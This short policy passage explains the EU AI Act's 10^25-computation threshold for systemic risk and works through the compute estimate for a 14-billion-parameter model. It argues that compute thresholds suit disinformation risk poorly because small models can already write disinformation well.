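The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations to train a model. Researchers estimate that number with a simple formula:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × word pieces in the training text

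Training a model with 14 billion parameters, the size of the most compliant one in *InfoOps Bench*, on 20 trillion word pieces would take about 1.7 × 10^24 calculations, a sixth of the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but otherwise the strictest duties apply to the largest models. This approach suits dangers that only the most capable models pose, but it suits disinformation poorly because a small model can already write it well.
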